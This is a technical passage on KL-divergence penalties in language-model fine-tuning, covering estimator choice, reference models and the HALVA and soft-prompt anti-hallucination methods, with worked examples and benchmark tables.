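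π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Substituting this back into the objective gives J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is a constant, so every other distribution scores lower than π*, by β times its reverse KL from π*.

Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities under this formula. If the reward does not depend on the model's answers about a fact, the optimum leaves those answers unchanged. This holds only if training can set the distribution for each prompt freely, which is impossible in a network with shared parameters.

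A forward KL penalty has a different optimum. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give it as

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( c − r(y) ),

where the constant c is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. The next table applies both formulas to a faulty scorer that gives Sydney a reward of 1 and the other cities 0.

| Penalty | β | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
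|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0.035 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.033 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.927 | 0.005 |

At β = 1, the direction of the KL penalty hardly matters. At β = 0.1, Canberra's probability is almost 7 percent under forward KL but about 1 in 8,000 under reverse KL. This is because the probability of a low-reward answer falls exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL but only in proportion to β under forward KL. If the scorer rewarded Canberra, the same formulas would make the correct answer more likely.

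Forward KL does not fully prevent collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, when one option has the highest reward, the total probability left for the others is at most β · (1 − ν) / Δ, where ν is the reference model's probability for that option and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. For the faulty scorer, this bound is 0.075 at β = 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.073, and 0.00075 at β = 0.001. In a 2026 paper cited by Shah and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the variety a model keeps depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

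Korbak and colleagues interpret the reverse-KL optimum π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This interpretation is most literal when β is 1 and r is a log-probability. In their example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

A fact checker could supply the evidence in the same way. If it gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, the posterior would be 0.887, 0.106 and 0.007. A false answer to which the reference model assigns a high probability would remain likely despite weak evidence against it, as with any strong Bayesian prior.

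On this Bayesian view, the method works because of the KL term. Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation degenerates without it, whereas methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution succeed without any reinforcement learning. They also admit that the Bayesian view gives little help with practical settings, which would include β.

### The choice of reference samples

The formulas above treat an answer as a single choice. In running text, both models' predictions depend on the preceding tokens, so the developer has to supply text on which to compare them. In principle, the definition of KL for whole sequences determines which text to use. Reverse KL adds up the next-token divergences along text that the tuned model generates, and forward KL adds them up along text from the reference model. In practice, developers also compute either divergence on text from other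 sources.

Task examples are the cheapest source, because the tuned model already processes them during training. Li and Hoiem used the images of the new task in this way. The drawback is that the penalty then pulls against the lesson. If the loss on an answer is −ln π(target) plus β times forward KL, the distribution that minimises it gives the target a probability of

( 1 + β · π_ref(target) ) / ( 1 + β ).

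If β = 1 and the reference model gave an answer a probability of 0.001, training can raise that probability only to about 0.50. Task examples also contain little information about other subjects, so a penalty on medical questions does not directly preserve the model's answers about capital cities.

General text, such as sentences from Wikipedia, covers more subjects and conflicts less with the new task. Its coverage is still limited by word order, because the penalty compares predictions of the next token given the preceding text. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" constrains the prediction of "Australia" from the words before it, but not the prediction of "Canberra" when a user asks for Australia's capital.

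Lambert describes how OpenAI, when training InstructGPT, added a term that rewards high probability on pre-training documents, to repair drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. This term needs no reference model. Training on documents also minimises forward KL, but with the documents in place of the reference model. The model therefore learns what the documents state, which might correct an error that the reference model makes, whereas a KL penalty on the same documents would preserve it.

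Forward KL is defined as an average over text sampled from the reference model, and the developer needs to generate this text only once, before training. The developer can choose prompts that ask for particular facts the way users will.

On-policy text takes the most compute of any source because the model has to generate it at each training step, unless the training method already does so, as reinforcement learning does. The text reflects the model's current behaviour, so it is well suited to detecting new fabrications. It offers less protection to knowledge that the model has stopped expressing, because the text no longer includes the contexts that would lead to it. Its coverage also depends on the prompts, since responses to mathematics problems, for example, rarely mention the founders of companies.

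No practical set of reference samples covers every fact a model knows. The penalty protects the missing facts only indirectly, through weights they share with facts in the samples. An update that would damage many facts at once will probably also change the model's predictions on some of the samples, and the penalty will oppose it. Gekhman and colleagues saw lower accuracy on types of fact absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that such shared effects are real. But the model can still get facts outside the samples wrong when the penalty is zero on every sample.

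### Exact sums and sampled estimates

Software can compute KL exactly at any one position in a text by summing over the whole vocabulary, which requires both models' probabilities for every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens requires 100 million probabilities from each model. An exact sum over all possible responses is infeasible because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length.

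Many implementations therefore look only at the tokens that the tuned model happened to generate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three estimators of reverse KL that need nothing more. With r = π_ref(y) / π(y), where r now stands for this ratio and not a reward, they are

k1 = −ln r,

k2 = ½ · (ln r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The first, k1, is the log ratio from the definition. Its average is correct, but individual values vary widely and are negative whenever the reference model gives the sampled token more probability than the tuned model does. The second is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds r − 1 to k1. This cancels much of the variation and leaves the average unchanged, because r averages exactly 1 over the tuned model's samples.

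The mildly damaged model from the first section, which gives Canberra 0.50, Sydney 0.45 and Melbourne 0.05, shows all three at work.

| Sampled answer | Ratio r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.400 | −0.336 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Sydney | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Melbourne | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over samples | | 0.096 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.450 | 0.062 | 0.045 |

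The true reverse KL is 0.096 nats. The k2 average is about 10 percent too high, and k1 varies ten times as much as k3. Schulman's tests used pairs of normal distributions and ten million samples. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2 percent. When the true KL was 0.5, the bias of k2 rose to 25 percent, and the standard deviations were closer together, at 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3.

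The average of k1 over a small batch can be negative, although KL never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise with Rao–Blackwellization, which keeps the sampled text but replaces the estimate at each position with the exact KL there, computed by summing over the vocabulary.

All of these estimates require text from the right model. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is still a non-negative measure of difference when applied to text from any other source, but it no longer estimates KL in either direction. A developer who wants a KL penalty on Wikipedia sentences should therefore sum over the vocabulary.

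### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of KL does not guarantee a correct training step. When the model's parameters change, the average of an estimator K over sampled responses changes for two reasons. The value of K for each response changes, and so does the probability of sampling that response. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇ln π(y)].

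A developer can subtract K from the reward, as in early work on human feedback, or add it to the loss. Subtracting K from the reward treats it as a fixed score, so it contributes only the second term. When K is added to the loss, automatic differentiation passes through K but not through the random sampling, so K contributes only the first term.

For k1, the entire gradient is in the second term. The first term averages to Σ π(y) · ∇ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise but, on average, no penalty.

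For k3, the first term averages to −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇ln π(y), which is the gradient of forward KL. A developer who puts k3 in the loss has therefore chosen forward KL at each token, whether intentionally or not. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, does this as standard, although its developers described it as using an estimate of reverse KL. Tang and Munos consider this a bug. They point out that the penalty comes entirely from the added r − 1, which Schulman introduced only to reduce noise. Multiplying r − 1 by a constant would leave the KL estimate correct on average but multiply the strength of the penalty.

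k2 is a biased estimate of KL, but it gives the correct gradient for reverse KL when used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore uses a hybrid, with k3 for the reported value and k2 for the training gradient.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
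| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL at each token | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward KL term | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

The minus sign in the fourth row may help explain the collapse. The two KL directions nearly cancel when the model is close to the reference, so the penalty almost vanishes. When the model is further away, the forward term can push it further still.

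These results come from training Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with four values of β between 0.05 and 1. Shah and colleagues also compared the two stable arrangements on other tests. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, with relative gains of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the science questions. The science tests require reasoning as well as knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about facts. The scores also compare two trained models, so they don't show how many correct answers either model lost in training.

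The arrangement that scored lower had stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, and Shah and colleagues could not explain why. Sampling noise may be a factor. If Canberra's probability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.001, the k3 gradient has a weight of 700 when the model samples Canberra, but that happens only once in 1,000 attempts. Shah and colleagues drew five responses per prompt, so the correction for a lost answer would nearly always be absent, whereas a sum over the vocabulary would always include it.

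Direction and placement matter less when the model stays near its starting point. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the k3 loss and a correct reverse-KL gradient achieved similar rewards at similar divergences. They suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly equal at such short distances. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, the correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, but the k3 loss made little progress.

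Even a correct gradient at each token is incomplete, because it omits that token's effect on the text that follows. If a model begins a biography with the wrong profession, many later sentences will also diverge from the reference model. A gradient for the whole sequence includes the early token's effect on those later divergences, and in Tang and Munos's imitation experiment it reduced KL faster than any token-by-token version. Asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the model generates the text, biases all four arrangements that Shah and colleagues tested.

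### The choice of reference model

The reference model determines which behaviour counts as unchanged. A pretrained model has not lost facts to later training, but its style differs greatly from an assistant's. Lambert compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a list of loosely related events. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned descendant, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both give the same fact, so most of the KL between these responses would come from format. Much of the penalty against the base model would therefore discourage the change that the developer wants.

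According to Lambert, developers therefore most often use the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage as the reference. That model already has the right format, so the penalty falls more heavily on changes in content. But if instruction tuning damaged a fact, the reference lacks it too, and the penalty makes it harder to relearn.

A compromise is to use a lightly adapted copy, which the developer makes by briefly training the pretrained model on examples in the new format and then freezing it. Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts did little harm in the early epochs, which suggests that a short adaptation can change the format with little loss of knowledge.

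The quality of the reference model matters as much as its format. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a KL penalty preserves useful variety when the base model is capable and can hinder learning when it is weak. The direction of the penalty may matter more when the reference is imperfect. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the reference was a heuristic modification of the current model's probabilities, and forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL. The paper attributes this to forward KL's softer constraint, which discourages the model from discarding plausible tokens without forcing it to copy a flawed target.

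Some developers update the reference during training. They can replace it with the current model at intervals or move it gradually toward the current model, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) does with an exponential moving average. Updating gives the model room to keep learning. Shah and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

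Updating the reference seriously weakens the penalty's protection of facts. Suppose Canberra's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.30 in four equal steps, and the reference is updated after each one. If all other answers are grouped together, each step has a forward KL of only about 0.02 nats, for a total of 0.085. Measured against the original model, the same change has a forward KL of 0.339, four times as much. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a moving reference penalises a series of small losses less than a fixed reference penalises their combined effect. Once the reference has lost an answer, the penalty no longer helps restore it.

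## Training with a contrastive loss and a KL penalty together

A contrastive loss can fall even as the correct answer becomes less likely, and a KL penalty applies equally to true and false answers. Adding the penalty to the contrastive loss should therefore keep the correct answer from becoming unlikely along with the hallucinated one. The main experiments used HALVA, on image descriptions, and a soft prompt that Siddiqui and colleagues trained for text questions.

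### How HALVA makes its training pairs

*Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) presents HALVA, which is designed to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes objects or attributes that the picture doesn't show. These errors often involve things that usually appear together. For example, LLaVA-v1.5 13B, an open model that answers questions about images, reported a toothpick in a photograph of a knife, a spoon and a fork. It also wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether there was a tie in a picture of a wedding cake. LLaVA-v1.5 tends to answer "yes" to most yes-or-no questions.

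The training images came from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 pictures with labels for the objects in them. Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, wrote correct descriptions from the pictures and their labels. The team then made a hallucinated version of each description by replacing only some of its phrases. In one example, skateboarding became rollerblading, the skate park became a roller rink, and a white shirt became a black dress.

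For about 9,000 descriptions, the replacements were objects that often occur with the real ones in a large dataset. For another 11,000, a language model suggested the replacements. The remaining 1,500 examples were yes-or-no questions with the answer reversed. This gave about 21,500 pairs, with an average of eight altered phrases each. The negatives imitate a common kind of mistake, but the model being trained did not make any of them itself.

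### The two parts of the loss

The contrastive part of the loss, L_a, is the earlier pairwise loss averaged over a response's altered phrases, with no correction for phrase length. L_a excludes words that the two responses share, so it doesn't directly train ordinary grammar.

The model processes the two responses separately, so it conditions each phrase on the earlier words of its own response. In one of the paper's examples, "A young man in a white shirt" becomes "A young woman in a black dress". "Man" and "woman" both follow "A young", so they are alternatives at the same position. But "white shirt" follows "A young man in a", while "black dress" follows "A young woman in a". Lowering the probability of "black dress" after an error may do little to improve sentences that start correctly. Each response has eight altered phrases, so most of the comparisons are between phrases that follow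 different words. The yes-or-no answers avoid this problem because each is a single word.

The paper prints the KL part as

L_d = Σ π_ref(t) · [ ln π_ref(t) − ln π(t) ],

where the sum runs over the positions in a reference sample and t is the token that appears at each position. This formula is not a KL divergence, which would sum over the whole vocabulary at every position. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the tuned model gives it 0.9, the printed term is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.29. The loss would keep falling until the tuned model gave the token a probability of 1. In effect, the formula describes ordinary supervised training on the reference text, with more weight on the tokens that the reference model already predicts well.

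The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix instead computes forward KL at each position, which is zero only when the two models agree. For every token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the log ratio of the two models' probabilities by the reference model's probability, then sums the results over the vocabulary and all positions. The code divides the total by the number of examples but not by their length, so many small changes in a long text can add up. A change of 0.001 nats at each of 100 positions adds as much to the penalty as a change of 0.1 nats at one.

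HALVA's reference samples are separate from its training pairs. In the project's code repository, *Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment for Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) list them as a random subset of LLaVA-v1.5's instruction-tuning data. HALVA therefore compares the two models' next-token predictions on existing text rather than on text sampled from the reference model.

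The complete loss is L_a + α · L_d. The KL coefficient α was 0.4 for LLaVA-v1.5 7B, 0.5 for the 13B version and 0.2 for VILA-v1.5 13B, a model of similar design. The team froze the parts that process images and trained the language model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. Training the 7B model for one pass through the data took 342 steps and about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

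### Effects on hallucination

Sarkar and colleagues compared HALVA with two other methods that start from the same 7B model. HA-DPO, a 2023 method by Zhao and colleagues, uses direct preference optimisation, which compares whole responses instead of phrases. EOS, a 2024 method by Yue and colleagues, trains the model to get better at deciding when to end a description.

The table below uses several benchmarks. CHAIR counts objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. AMBER tests both free descriptions and yes-or-no questions, and its coverage score is the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 judges answers to varied questions about images. TextVQA, VQA-v2 and MME measure general ability with images, and TextVQA asks about writing in them.

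| Measure | Base model | HALVA | HA-DPO | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR: captions with an invented object (%) | 50.0 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| CHAIR: invented share of mentioned objects (%) | 15.4 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Average caption length | 100.6 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 79.7 |
| AMBER: hallucination rate (%) | 36.4 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 22.7 |
| AMBER: coverage (%) | 51.0 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| AMBER: F1 on yes-or-no questions | 74.7 | 83.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
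| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TextVQA | 58.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| VQA-v2 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| MME | 1510.7 | 1527.0 | 1502.6 | 1424.4 |

HALVA reduced hallucination in captions, but HA-DPO reduced it slightly more on all three caption measures. EOS had by far the lowest AMBER hallucination rate, but its captions were a fifth shorter than the base model's and covered fewer of the real objects. HALVA's captions shrank by 8 percent, but it was the only one of the three methods to raise coverage, so shorter captions alone don't explain its improvement.

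HALVA's largest gain was on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where F1, which combines precision and recall, rose 8.7 points from the base model's 74.7 to 83.4. Much of this gain seems to come from the small set of yes-or-no training examples. When the team trained on all the descriptions without those examples, F1 was 74.1, slightly below the base model's. But one run on a reduced set of descriptions reached 79.8 without any yes-or-no examples, so they can't be the whole explanation.

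The 13B model improved unevenly. Its AMBER F1 rose from 73.1 to 86.5, but its AMBER hallucination rate barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4 percent. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.2 to 45.4 percent, a much smaller drop than in the 7B model. Answering yes-or-no questions correctly and writing accurate descriptions are evidently different skills, and the training mainly improved the first in this model.

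Results on MMHal-Bench were also mixed. The 7B model's average score rose from 2.11 to 2.25 out of 6, but its hallucination rate stayed at 0.54. A more detailed table in the same paper lists the base model's rate as 0.56, so the rate may have improved slightly. However, the 7B model's score on attribute questions fell from 3.06 to 2.78, and its F1 for object relations on AMBER fell from 65.6 to 63.1.

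### Effects on general ability

HALVA 7B kept almost all of the base model's general ability. Its TextVQA score fell by less than 0.1 points and its VQA-v2 score didn't change. Its scores rose on MME, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, the last two by 1.0 and 1.8 points. The 13B and VILA models stayed level or improved on nearly every general test, and their largest drop was 0.2 points, for VILA on TextVQA. HA-DPO and EOS lost 1.6 and 3.1 points on TextVQA, and Sarkar and colleagues report statistically significant drops on general tasks for both.

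The TextVQA result is not fully independent of the training, because the reference samples include images from the TextVQA collection. The KL penalty therefore directly discouraged changes to the model's outputs on material close to the test, while HA-DPO and EOS had no penalty on those samples. A fairer check would use a skill that neither the training pairs nor the reference samples cover. All five general benchmarks also involve images, so they don't measure how well the model recalls facts from pre-training without an image.

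To separate the effect of the data from that of the loss, the team retrained HA-DPO on HALVA's pairs and retuned its settings. The share of invented objects in captions rose to 14.6 percent, from 11.0 percent with HA-DPO's own data. AMBER F1 was 77.7, compared with 83.4 for HALVA. The training pairs alone therefore don't explain HALVA's results.

This retrained HA-DPO model scored 1508.9 on MME, only 1.8 points below the base model, compared with a drop of 8.1 points when HA-DPO was trained on its own data. Training on small edits may preserve general ability better whatever the loss, although the retrained model also reduced hallucination much less. HALVA's loss couldn't be used on HA-DPO's data because that data doesn't match each hallucinated phrase to a correct one.

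### Divergence and the loss of ability

Sarkar and colleagues measured how far each of the three methods moved the 7B model from its starting point. HA-DPO and EOS moved it much further than HALVA did, and the researchers conclude that this divergence caused the poor scores on general tasks.

Three models are too few to support that conclusion. The methods differ in their training data, their losses and whether they compare phrases or whole responses, and any of these could harm general ability. HALVA trains directly to keep the divergence small, while EOS mainly changes when a description ends. A model could also diverge a great deal by adopting a new style without losing any ability.

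Varying α gives better evidence because it changes only the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.01, the 7B model moved far from its initial state, and it stayed closer as α increased. In one example at 0.01, the model was asked for a one-sentence caption of a painting and repeated a phrase about a white house and a pink house until the text broke off. In the other, it described a photograph of a man and a girl correctly but left out the man's tie and the girl's dress, which the model trained at 0.4 mentioned.

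A penalty that is too weak can damage the model's writing. But the paper reports scores for the different values of α only on MME-Hall, a set of hallucination questions, and not on TextVQA or the other general tests, so it doesn't show whether general ability declines steadily as divergence grows or only after the text starts to break down.

On MME-Hall, the 7B model did best with α between 0.3 and 0.4, and above 0.4 it behaved much like the base model. The 13B model did best between 0.4 and 0.6. HALVA's final results also include MME-Hall, where the 7B score rose from 648.3 to 665.0 and the 13B score from 643.3 to 675.0. These gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new questions, because α was chosen using the same test.

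### A worked example of the combined loss

We can add the KL penalty to the earlier example of a lost answer. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct answer, 0.20 to the hallucinated answer and 0.50 to everything else. Training minimises the pairwise loss plus 0.4 times the forward KL, both computed on this prompt.

| Result of training | Correct | Hallucinated | Everything else | Contrastive loss | Forward KL | Combined loss |
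|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Collapse | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.968 | 0.065 | 1.281 | 0.577 |
| Improvement | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.467 | 0.033 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.226 | 0.159 |

The contrastive loss alone is lower for the collapse than for the improvement. With the KL penalty added, the collapse has a higher total loss than the unchanged model, and the improvement has less than a third of the total loss of either.

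The minimum can be found exactly. Let s be the combined probability of the correct and hallucinated answers, and let q be the correct answer's share of s. The reference model has s₀ = 0.50 and q₀ = 0.60. The contrastive loss is −ln q, so it doesn't depend on s. The forward KL splits into a part for each variable:

KL = s₀ · ln(s₀/s) + (1 − s₀) · ln[(1 − s₀)/(1 − s)]
+ s₀ · { q₀ · ln(q₀/q) + (1 − q₀) · ln[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q)] }.

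Only the first line depends on s, and it is smallest when s = s₀. At the minimum, "everything else" therefore keeps its original probability of 0.50. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = (1 + α · s₀ · q₀) / (1 + α · s₀) = 1.12 / 1.20 = 0.933,

and multiplying by 0.50 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.467. The same calculation holds for any positive α, so the minimum always leaves the correct answer more probable than it was at the start.

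The value of α still matters because training doesn't necessarily reach the minimum. When α is 0.01, the loss is 0.011 at the minimum and 0.077 at the collapse, while no change still has a loss of 0.511, so the collapse achieves most of the possible reduction. If updates that lower the probability of the hallucinated answer also tend to lower that of the correct one, a penalty this weak will do little to prevent the collapse. In this example, the collapse has a higher loss than no change only when α is above about 0.35.

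### When the penalty uses other prompts

In the example, the KL penalty applies to the same prompt as the contrastive loss, so any collapse raises it directly. HALVA computes the penalty on other prompts, so it protects against collapse only indirectly. If the collapse had no effect on these reference samples, the KL would be zero and only the contrastive loss would remain. The loss would then be 0.065 for the collapse and 0.105 for the improvement, so training would favour the collapse.

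The penalty can prevent this only if the update that causes the collapse also changes the model's predictions on the reference samples. With α at 0.4, the collapse would have a higher total loss than the improvement only if it added about 0.10 nats more KL on those samples. To have a higher total loss than no change, it would have to add about 1.1 nats. Broad damage, such as repetitive text, easily adds that much because HALVA sums the KL over every position. Losing one object's name might not change the predictions on the reference text enough for the penalty to prevent it.

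A KL penalty on the training prompts, however, works against what the contrastive loss is teaching. For the 7B model, when Sarkar and colleagues applied the penalty to the training pairs' prompts and correct responses, 47.4 percent of captions contained an invented object, compared with 41.4 percent when they applied it to LLaVA's instruction data. AMBER F1 was also worse, at 81.7 instead of 83.4, but MME-Hall was slightly better, at 668.3 instead of 665.0.

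Sarkar and colleagues suggest that text from the model's earlier training gives a better estimate of how far the model has moved. Another plausible explanation is that the two losses conflict directly when they share a prompt. Sarkar and colleagues don't report the general benchmarks for both arrangements, so the experiment shows a drawback of using the training prompts but not whether those prompts protect more of the model's ability.

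They also tried LLaVA-v1.5 13B as the reference while training the 7B model. The larger model is better on most benchmarks, but using it as the reference gave worse results. An invented object appeared in 45.2 percent of captions, and the MME-Hall score fell to 640.0, from 648.3 before this training. With a different model as the reference, the KL divergence is already above zero when training starts, so the penalty pulls the 7B model towards another model's predictions instead of preserving its own.

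### A soft prompt for text models

Siddiqui and colleagues apply their loss to questions without images. They train only the soft prompt, so the reference model is the same model without the prompt, and they don't need to keep a second set of weights.

Each training triplet contained a question, a hallucinated answer and a factual answer. HaluEval, a benchmark that includes plausible wrong answers generated by a language model, was the source of 8,000 triplets. Another 600 came from TruthfulQA, with each question's best incorrect answer used as the hallucinated one.

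The separate preservation loss uses questions from TriviaQA, a collection written by trivia enthusiasts:

L = CE(f) + β · KL(tuned ‖ reference),

where CE(f) is again the average loss per token on the factual answer. Both losses include a reverse KL over the answer tokens, so the penalty covers the contrastive questions as well as the trivia questions. For Gemma 3 12B, the KL coefficient was 1 on the contrastive questions and 3.8 on the trivia questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values were 1.2 and 7.

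Penalising the contrastive questions directly should help, but this loss is harder to control than HALVA's because the gradient-ascent term has no minimum. Adding reverse KL doesn't create one, since an answer the model stops giving adds nothing to the KL. The three-outcome example shows this with Gemma's late-training settings, where the factual answer has a weight of 0.9 and both the hallucination penalty and the KL coefficient are 1. Without the small abstention term, the loss is −0.53 for no change, −2.16 for the improvement and −2.50 for the collapse.

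With these settings, the collapse has a lower loss than the improvement, even though the KL penalty is computed on the same prompt. If training could lower the hallucinated answer's probability to 0.002 and move the lost probability to the correct answer, the loss would be −5.34, so the loss doesn't reward making the correct answer less likely in itself. The danger arises when both answers become less likely together. In practice, other things limit the damage, including the small size of the soft prompt, training for only three or four epochs, and the separate loss on trivia questions.

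### Results and ablations for the soft prompt

The table shows the percentages of hallucinated and correct answers before and after training, as judged by GPT-4.1. The remaining answers are abstentions. MedHallu contains medical questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that were hard even for the leading models when it was released.

| Test set | Gemma: hallucinated | Gemma: correct | Llama: hallucinated | Llama: correct |
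|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 58.0 → 55.0 | 38.0 → 39.0 | 59.7 → 60.7 | 34.0 → 38.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.7 → 65.9 | 30.9 → 31.3 | 76.5 → 71.4 | 22.1 → 24.9 |
| WebQuestions | 40.0 → 37.3 | 55.0 → 56.0 | 52.0 → 41.3 | 45.0 → 51.7 |
| MedHallu | 62.0 → 57.7 | 29.0 → 29.7 | 67.3 → 64.3 | 22.0 → 19.0 |
| SimpleQA | 87.2 → 86.3 | 9.0 → 10.3 | 90.7 → 92.0 | 6.7 → 7.3 |

Gemma's share of correct answers rose by at most 1.3 percentage points on any test set. On TruthfulQA, it answered 68 of 217 questions correctly, up from 67. The paper reports that the other test sets had 500 questions each, but many of its percentages are possible only with a different number, such as 300. For SimpleQA, the original Gemma's figures fit 500 questions and those with the soft prompt fit 300, so the two versions may not have answered the same set of questions.

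These totals also can't show factual forgetting directly. A model that gains ten correct answers and loses nine has the same net gain as a model that gains one and loses none. Siddiqui and colleagues report only the totals, so it isn't clear how many answers that were correct before training stayed correct.

They compared the soft prompt with three ways of changing the wording of the prompt, such as telling the model to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't know. The comparison used an F-score,

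F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a),

where c, i and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect and abstained answers. An abstention counts half as much against the model as a wrong answer. The soft prompt had the highest F-score in nine of the ten combinations of model and test set.

A higher F-score doesn't always mean fewer hallucinations. On HaluEval, Llama's F-score rose from 35.1 to 38.3 even though it hallucinated slightly more, because it abstained less and gave more correct answers. The exception among the ten was Llama on medical questions, where telling the model to plan its answer first raised the share of correct answers from 22.0 to 27.7 percent, while the soft prompt lowered it. None of the comparisons involved fine-tuning the model's weights with the same loss, so they don't show whether a soft prompt preserves facts better than ordinary fine-tuning.

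The TruthfulQA ablations, mentioned earlier for their hallucination counts, also give some idea of which parts protect correct answers. The results below are the reported percentages converted back into numbers of questions.

| Version | Hallucinated | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma without a soft prompt | 147 | 3 | 67 |
| Full method | 143 | 6 | 68 |
| Without the separate preservation loss | 146 | 4 | 67 |
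| Without either KL penalty | 151 | 6 | 60 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 152 | 4 | 61 |
| Without the gradual shift from abstention | 155 | 4 | 58 |

Compared with before training, Gemma answered seven fewer questions correctly when trained without the KL penalties and one more when trained with them. This is consistent with the penalties protecting factual answers, but the two trained versions differ by only eight questions on a single test.

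The preservation loss was meant to preserve correct answers, but it made the least difference. Training on that loss alone, with its KL penalty, reduced the number of correct answers from 67 to 61. TriviaQA contains obscure questions with short answers, while TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so training on one may not help with the other. A test on held-out TriviaQA questions might have shown a larger benefit.

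The evidence for a third combined method is weaker still. In *AutoRAG-LoRA*, Dwivedi and Mishra (2025) trained small adapters for Mistral 7B to keep its answers close to retrieved documents. They report that the hallucination rate fell from 35.4 to 18.9 percent, compared with 27.8 percent without the KL loss. Ordinary adapter training, with neither hallucination detection nor a KL loss, reached 26.1 percent. The system's own classifier triggered the corrections during training and counted the hallucinations afterwards, on only 100 to 200 questions per dataset. Dwivedi and Mishra did not test whether the model kept its other abilities.

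## Preference optimisation as a contrast against the reference model

HALVA adds a separate KL penalty to its contrastive loss, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the reference model into the contrast. DPO trains on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a response that a person or another model preferred, and one that they rejected. If the preferred response is true and the rejected one is false, DPO works as a contrastive loss against hallucination.

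### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the optimum of the KL-penalised reward given earlier, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z, where Z is the normalising sum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.

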